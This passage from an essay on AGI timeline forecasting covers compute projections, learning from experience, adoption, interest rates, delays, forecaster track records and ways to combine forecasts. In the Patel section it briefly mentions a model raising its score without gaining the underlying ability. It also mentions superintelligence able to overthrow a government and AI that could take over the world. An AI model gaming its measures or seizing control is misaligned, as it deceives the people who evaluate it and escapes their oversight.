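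If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the world's population performs about 8 × 10²⁴ a second. NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ a second at the end of 2024, or 1/2,000 as many. Erdil projected that 20 years of falling prices and $10 trillion of annual spending would raise the total above that of all human brains combined.

But AI doesn't need as much computing power as all human brains combined to automate remote work. If 500 million people do such work, the gap at the end of 2024 was a factor of 125. Closing that gap would take seven doublings of the stock of chips instead of eleven, which would be four years sooner if the stock doubled every year. Todd estimates that existing chips could already run the equivalent of about 100 million workers with the abilities of GPT-5. Those abilities fall well short of what all remote jobs need, so Erdil could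 answer that each more capable worker will need more computation.

### Patel on learning from experience

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was for some time a leading proponent of a different bottleneck, the inability of language models to learn on the job. He made the case in his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. A human employee is often of little use at first and becomes valuable by building up context, noticing mistakes and improving with practice. A model starts each session with the same abilities, plus whatever notes it receives. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. His median estimate for when AI would learn on the job as easily as a person was 2032.

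In early 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives the sudden progress in mathematics as an important reason for the change. AI had solved famous problems without being able to ask deep questions or start new fields. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians also want understanding. It matters less in AI development, because companies mostly want methods that work and can test many of these automatically. Patel therefore thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

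In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that weak learning makes models less productive, and gives the example that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he now expects automated researchers to fix this weakness, and thinks they could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, because a model can raise its score without gaining the ability the score should represent. Patel answered that researchers already have useful measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods developed for one task often work elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation. He also cited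 a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better architectures did. Most of those data gains came from filtering and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

This is a good answer for the first stage of training, but learning a job requires feedback that may take months to arrive. No automatic test yet shows that a model would become a better colleague over a year. Patel's change of mind is evidence that the 2026 results persuaded an informed sceptic, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem he described.

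### Slow adoption and the date of AGI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the industrial revolution, so "normal" includes technologies with very large effects. They treat the invention of methods, the development of useful products, and the slow spread of those products through society as separate stages. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods around the motors.

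Some economic evidence is consistent with such bottlenecks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracking AI's effect from writing code to the finished product. AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, the speed-up formula would give a 30% rise in releases when coding makes up 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This calculation treats more coding activity as faster work, which may be too generous because some of the extra code may be of little use.

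National statistics show even less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s. But the gains from a useful technology can easily go unnoticed in such a figure. If AI saved 20% of the time on tasks that make up 10% of labour costs, productivity would rise by 2%. Spread over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, no larger than many ordinary fluctuations.

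None of this is strong evidence about when AI will become capable of all cognitive work. If society needs 15 years to adopt AGI, then AGI arriving in 2028 would have large economic effects in 2043, and AGI arriving in 2045 would have them in 2060. Economic statistics for 2026 would look about the same in both cases, so the likelihood ratio between the two arrival dates is close to 1.

Slow adoption is evidence about AGI timelines when it reveals a missing ability. If companies have tried AI and found that it can't learn their business, the obstacle is the technology rather than cautious managers. Slow adoption could also delay AGI directly, because revenue from AI pays for chips. Erdil expects AI progress to accelerate most only after AI has automated much of the economy, which would then supply more chips, data and money.

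AI companies, however, don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their systems. Patel reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 in a single summer. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework has an exception for this kind of feedback. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. He also argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but someone can accept that and still expect AGI by 2030.

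### What interest rates imply

Unlike productivity statistics, financial market prices reflect expectations about the future. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that expecting AGI soon should raise long-term interest rates. People who expect to become much richer, or to be killed by AI, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. The inflation-adjusted rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the three concluded that investors did not expect AGI within decades.

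A standard formula for the inflation-adjusted interest rate is

interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

where θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Take an impatience of 1% a year, θ = 1 and normal growth of 1.5%, which gives 2.5%. If investors were certain that AGI would raise growth to 10% a year from the tenth year on, the 30-year rate would be 8.2%. With a 50% chance of AGI it would be 4.3%, and with a 20% chance only 3.1%. (The bond's price, not its interest rate, is the average over the two outcomes, which pulls the rate towards the ordinary case.) Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors weren't sure of AGI, but they can't easily distinguish a 20% chance from none. Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could move rates by as much.

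*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or thought extreme outcomes less likely. That fits poorly with the idea that investors were starting to expect AGI, although those who fear for their wages may save more, which would lower yields even as they took AI more seriously. Bond prices also combine beliefs about AI's capabilities, its economic effects and who will benefit, so they are a poor guide to when AGI itself will arrive.

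### Delays that have nothing to do with the technology

Governments could delay AGI by regulating it or agreeing to a pause, and companies could adopt the pause that Christiano wants. A law in one country would delay AGI less than a global treaty would, because developers elsewhere could continue. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about dates, but both think that antagonising China makes such a treaty harder to reach if one proves necessary.

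War or a blockade could cut off the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Epoch AI found that physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which combine to 10.8-fold. If computation stopped growing for a year while algorithms kept their pace, developers would lose about half a year of progress (ln 3.6 / ln 10.8 = 0.54). The loss would probably be larger, because developers also need computing power to improve algorithms. But war can also speed up research, as it did with nuclear weapons.

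An investment collapse like the one after the dotcom boom would slow the building of data centres. Existing chips and published methods would remain, so progress would continue, but more slowly.

The earlier lognormal example, with a median of 8 years, shows how such events change a distribution. Adding a 30% chance that all progress stops for five years, starting two years from now if AGI hasn't arrived by then, lowers the chance of AGI within five years from 33% to 26% and raises the median to almost 10 years. The 90th percentile moves only from 32 years to about 34. A single interruption of a few years therefore affects the near part of the curve most, and a delay would have to last decades to lengthen the tail much.

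Many of the earliest forecasts leave such events out. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that there is a one-in-three chance, "absent any slowing down", that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Someone who accepted that number but saw a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this outcome should put the overall chance at about 23%. The August forecasts from Lifland and colleagues and the survey by Müller and Bostrom also excluded some kinds of delay.

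Forecasters on Metaculus and the LEAP panel estimate when something will actually happen, so careful ones should already have allowed for pauses, wars and crashes. Davidson's calculation implicitly includes some accidental delays, because the years since 1956 include several collapses in AI funding. It doesn't account for a deliberate worldwide pause, which has never happened.

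## Weighing the sources and combining them into one distribution

The surveys, models and individual forecasts above give medians for AGI and similar milestones that range from the late 2020s to after 2100. To build a single distribution from them, a forecaster has to decide how much to trust each source and how to combine them. Past accuracy is a natural starting point, although nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself.

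### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Each superforecaster group then merged with a specialist group, debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to be resolved in 2024 and 2030.

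Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners. It is less puzzling if people seek support for what they already believe, especially when no result will prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

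The organisers have since scored the 38 of 172 questions that had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
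| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A standard way to score such forecasts is to take the logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how far trust should shift between them. On the Olympiad question, the ratio is 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, in favour of the specialists.

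The results on the four questions, like the exam scores of 2021 to 2023, largely share one cause, so multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence. The product is 65, which would turn equal trust in the two groups into 98% trust in the specialists. Counting the results as one observation of typical strength gives a ratio of 2.8, which raises trust in the specialists to only 74%.

Even that applies only to AI, since the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Specialists were further off on green technology, where they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress, which happened in AI but not in hydrogen.

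Most individuals also did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better group would have.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

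In his October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggests that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He attributes many of his errors to assuming that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace. He also misjudged how test scores rise. An increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress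 as one from 10% to 20%.

AI forecasting systems have made the same mistake. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Yet in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

A group that expected AGI soon predicted test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. But even this group greatly underestimated commercial success. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic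 and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over to AGI?

These results are weak evidence about who is right about AGI. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree less about future test scores than about what high scores imply. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, with a negligible difference in favor of the later group. The 2022 tournament also showed almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risks, though its long-range questions were about catastrophes, not arrival dates.

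An AGI forecast depends on both the speed of progress and the distance left to AGI, and 18 months of results test only the speed. If a forecaster expects AGI in 15 years and then learns that progress is 1.5 times as fast as they assumed, their estimate falls to 10 years, provided the distance stays the same. But another forecaster may think the distance is five times as long, and no test score from 2026 can show which of them is right. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

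Company leaders can see unreleased models, which helps them predict the next year but helps much less in predicting which capabilities AI will still lack in 2032. Their record of accurate predictions is therefore a good reason to correct the near part of a distribution, where the speed of current methods matters most, but a poor guide to its tail.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Three hypothetical forecasters have lognormal distributions with medians of 3, 10 and 30 years, each with a σ of 1. For a forecaster with median m, the probability of AGI within t years is Φ(ln(t/m)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

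The simplest way to combine the sources' forecasts is to average their probabilities for each date. The main alternative is to convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds (for three forecasters, the cube root of their product), and convert the result back into a probability.

| Forecast | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
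| Median of 3 years | 34% | 89% | 99% |
| Median of 10 years | 5% | 50% | 86% |
| Median of 30 years | 0.3% | 14% | 50% |
| Equal average of probabilities | 13% | 51% | 78% |
| Equal average of odds | 4% | 52% | 89% |
| Average of probabilities, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 19% | 62% | 85% |

The two equal-weight averages have nearly the same median, close to 10 years, but very different tails. Averaging probabilities gives an 80% interval of 1.6 to 57 years, while averaging odds gives 3 to 31. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within two years would get an estimate of 13% from averaging probabilities and 4% from averaging odds.

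Averaging probabilities is exactly right when the forecasts depend on competing hypotheses, one of which must be true, and the weights are the probabilities of those hypotheses. Each hypothesis then contributes its own probability times the chance of AGI within two years if it is true, and the overall chance is the sum of these contributions. If someone thinks the short hypothesis has a one-in-three chance of being right, and that AGI would then have about a one-in-three chance of arriving within two years, their overall chance must be at least about 11%, because that hypothesis alone contributes that much.

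Averaging odds suits people who have each already considered all the hypotheses. Another advantage is that updating the forecasts before or after combining them gives the same result. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, for example, the combined odds double too. However, extreme forecasts have a lot of influence. If one person gives AGI a 0% chance by 2030, the combined probability is zero, however confident the others are.

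### Epoch AI's two averages

Epoch AI used both methods in its review of AGI forecasts, most of which date from 2020 to 2023. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast. The review averaged probabilities for five explicit models, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight can represent the chance that those assumptions are right. It averaged odds for five judgements by individuals or groups.

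| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Five judgements | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The models' very late 90th percentile comes mostly from approaches that use only broad historical rates. Davidson's, which is one of these, had 28% of the weight. Another, with 16%, estimates how many times the world economy must double before its next shift to much faster growth.

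The choice of weights strongly affects the combined forecast. Staff members' trust in Cotra's biological anchors model ranged from 14% to 83%. The most sceptical and most trusting people were both professional AI forecasters looking at the same five models, but their weights, applied to the models' published probabilities, give a 16% and a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, respectively.

The two rows of the table overlap, which is a reason not to average them. Cotra appears in both, once for her model and once for a personal forecast that builds on it. Staff who trusted her model also tended to trust her forecast. Holden Karnofsky's judgement also drew on several of the models, and the Samotsvety team was included partly because its members had done well on Metaculus, which is another of the five judgements. Epoch AI kept the two averages separate and treated the models as a starting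 point for judgement.

Old forecasts also need updating for the time that has passed. The combined judgements gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2025 and 25% by 2030. Since AGI did not arrive by 2025, the chance by 2030 becomes (25 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 17%. That correction ignores everything learned about AI since 2023, most of which pointed towards earlier dates, so reusing the average without newer evidence would be a mistake.

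### Adjusting a model by judgement

Forecasters who build a model rarely accept its output unchanged. Lifland moved the Automated Coder date later to allow for errors in his model, but he put his January 2026 median for TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier than the model's. According to the AI Futures Project, he chose the earlier TED-AI date because the model didn't include AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy.

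Such adjustments are easier to check when the forecaster writes them as a mixture:

final probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × probability if the model is wrong

If the model gives an 80% chance of AGI within ten years, the forecaster would otherwise say 30%, and the weight on the model, w, is 0.7, the combined estimate is 65%. A critic can dispute the 0.7 or the 30%. If the forecaster instead shifts the estimate by 18 months without explanation, the critic has no stated assumption to dispute, and the shift may hide an influence that the forecaster hasn't noticed.

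### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two people each start with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, which is odds of 1 to 4. Both read the same report, judge its likelihood ratio to be 4, and arrive at 50%. A third person who treats their opinions as independent would multiply the starting odds by 4 twice and get 4 to 1, or 80%. The correct answer is 50%, since there is only one report. If the two had read different reports with unrelated evidence, 80% would be correct and the average of their answers would be too low. Combining forecasts well therefore requires knowing what evidence each one is based on.

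Deference causes the same problem even when no report is involved. If two more people join the three lognormal forecasters and both copy the one with the 3-year median, an equal average of all five raises the chance of AGI within two years from 13% to 22%, and within ten years from 51% to 66%. The median falls from almost 10 years to 5.5. Real evidence would have had nearly the same effect on the original three's combined forecast if it were four times as probable under the shortest forecast, and twice as probable under the middle one, as under the longest.

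Lifland moved his median AGI forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Their views may have been good evidence, but averaging his forecast with theirs counts those views twice. Greenblatt tries to limit this problem by publishing probabilities close to what he would believe before deferring to others. After deferring, his distribution is slightly wider and has a later median. Surveys could help by asking forecasters for their probabilities both before and after deferring.

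### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead most people to adopt a broad distribution rather than choose between short and long timelines. The experts draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields, which no one person can fully judge. Someone with a narrow range would have to think it unlikely that equally informed opponents see more clearly than they do. Many of the experts, including Kokotajlo, have broad distributions themselves.

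Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after the forecast. He gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within five years. A lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median would reach 90% after about 48 years, so his distribution has a heavier tail.

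Toby Ord gave several reasons for expecting a wait of more than a decade in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a conversation with Rob Wiblin recorded on 2 July. One is that AI keeps mastering tests that people thought were the last obstacle, and nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Another is that recent gains are concentrated in work that a computer can check. An AI can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and learn from the correct attempts, but to learn to run a café this way, it would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even so, Ord couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

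Disagreement among experts is a good reason to avoid a narrow distribution, but it doesn't determine how much weight each expert should get. Weighting them equally is a strong assumption, especially when some have copied others. In the 2022 tournament, disagreement survived four months of debate, which may reflect stubbornness as well as scarce evidence. An outsider who can't tell which side is being stubborn still has reason to take both seriously.

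A stronger objection is that new evidence should narrow the range even if some experts refuse to change their forecasts. Ord's essay and interview came before November 2026, when METR's study of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect automated AI research in 2027.

The three lognormal forecasters show how much such evidence can matter. Suppose it favours the short, middle and long forecasts in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Their weights become 57%, 29% and 14%, and the 80% interval changes from 1.6–57 years to 1.1–34 years. The upper end falls a lot, but the interval is still broad. With a ratio of 50 to 10 to 1, the 90th percentile falls to 16 years.

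The November evidence was probably not very decisive. As Tadepalli pointed out, many people with long timelines already accept that AI research could speed up, so METR's findings can't count heavily against their forecasts. Ord's median may well be too late now, but this evidence doesn't remove the case for a long tail.

### Reporting a distribution

A single year is a poor summary of such a forecast. Ord observes that people hear "four years" as "between three and five years", and that most treat a named year as a deadline. Giving three percentiles avoids much of this misunderstanding. For example, averaging the three lognormal forecasters' probabilities with equal weights gives a 10% chance of AGI within a year and a half, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 57. Readers also need the definition of the milestone, the date of the forecast, and whether it assumes that nobody slows development.

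Many people find even three percentiles confusing. When a reader asked Ord what to tell friends with no interest in statistics, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This leaves out the chance that it arrives after 2040, but it conveys the uncertainty better than a single year does.

The title *AI 2027* shows how a single year can take the place of the distribution behind it. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but one of the co-authors later explained that changing the nearly finished scenario would have been a lot of work. The launch announcement read out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

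The title got more attention than the qualification. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied its authors were confident about 2027. The group has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. After reporters mixed up the two men's forecasts, it also made Kokotajlo's settings the default on its forecasting website.

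Readers disagreed about whether the title was a mistake. One argued that when 2027 passes without AGI, people will dismiss the authors and miss their point, so a later year would have been wiser. Another replied that it is reasonable to warn people about a serious risk that could arrive sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%. The co-author considered a modal year acceptable as long as it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about the choice. The title was defensible by that standard, though a subtitle with a range would have been easy to add.

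### Planning across dates

Ord warns policymakers against two responses to a broad distribution. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until very shortly before AGI arrives, when only crude measures are left.

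He also thinks people working on AI risk give up too easily on slow projects, such as founding an organisation or writing a book. If a book takes five years to have an effect and there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A person with a much better opportunity in slow work should usually take it. Governments and the field as a whole need to prepare for every plausible date, but individuals can specialise.

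Greenblatt largely agrees with Ord that the distribution should be wide, but he thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thinks work aimed at early arrival is more valuable, because fewer people are doing it, the situation will have changed less by the time it matters, and he expects the danger to be greater if AGI arrives soon. He adds that such work usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AGI comes early.

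People disagree partly about when AGI will arrive and partly about how much a project is worth if AGI comes early or late. Suppose a project designed for early AGI is worth 3 units if AGI comes within five years and 0.5 if it comes later, while a slow project is worth nothing in the early case and 2 units in the late one. The projects have equal expected value when the chance of AGI within five years is one in three. At Ord's 20%, the slow project has 1.6 times the expected value of the early one. At Greenblatt's 50%, the early project has 1.75 times the expected value of the slow one. But if the early project were worth 6 units instead of 3 when AGI comes within five years, the two would be equal even at 20%, so two people who share a distribution can reasonably make different plans.

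Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Those planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to be conditional, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a given policy would change that chance. They suggest deciding in advance which observations should make planners reconsider their assumptions about long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

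By late 2026, AI had not clearly reached either threshold. But if the length of software task that it can complete with a 50% success rate keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that length will grow from one working week to two around March 2027. A government that reviews its plans once a year could easily learn of this months late.
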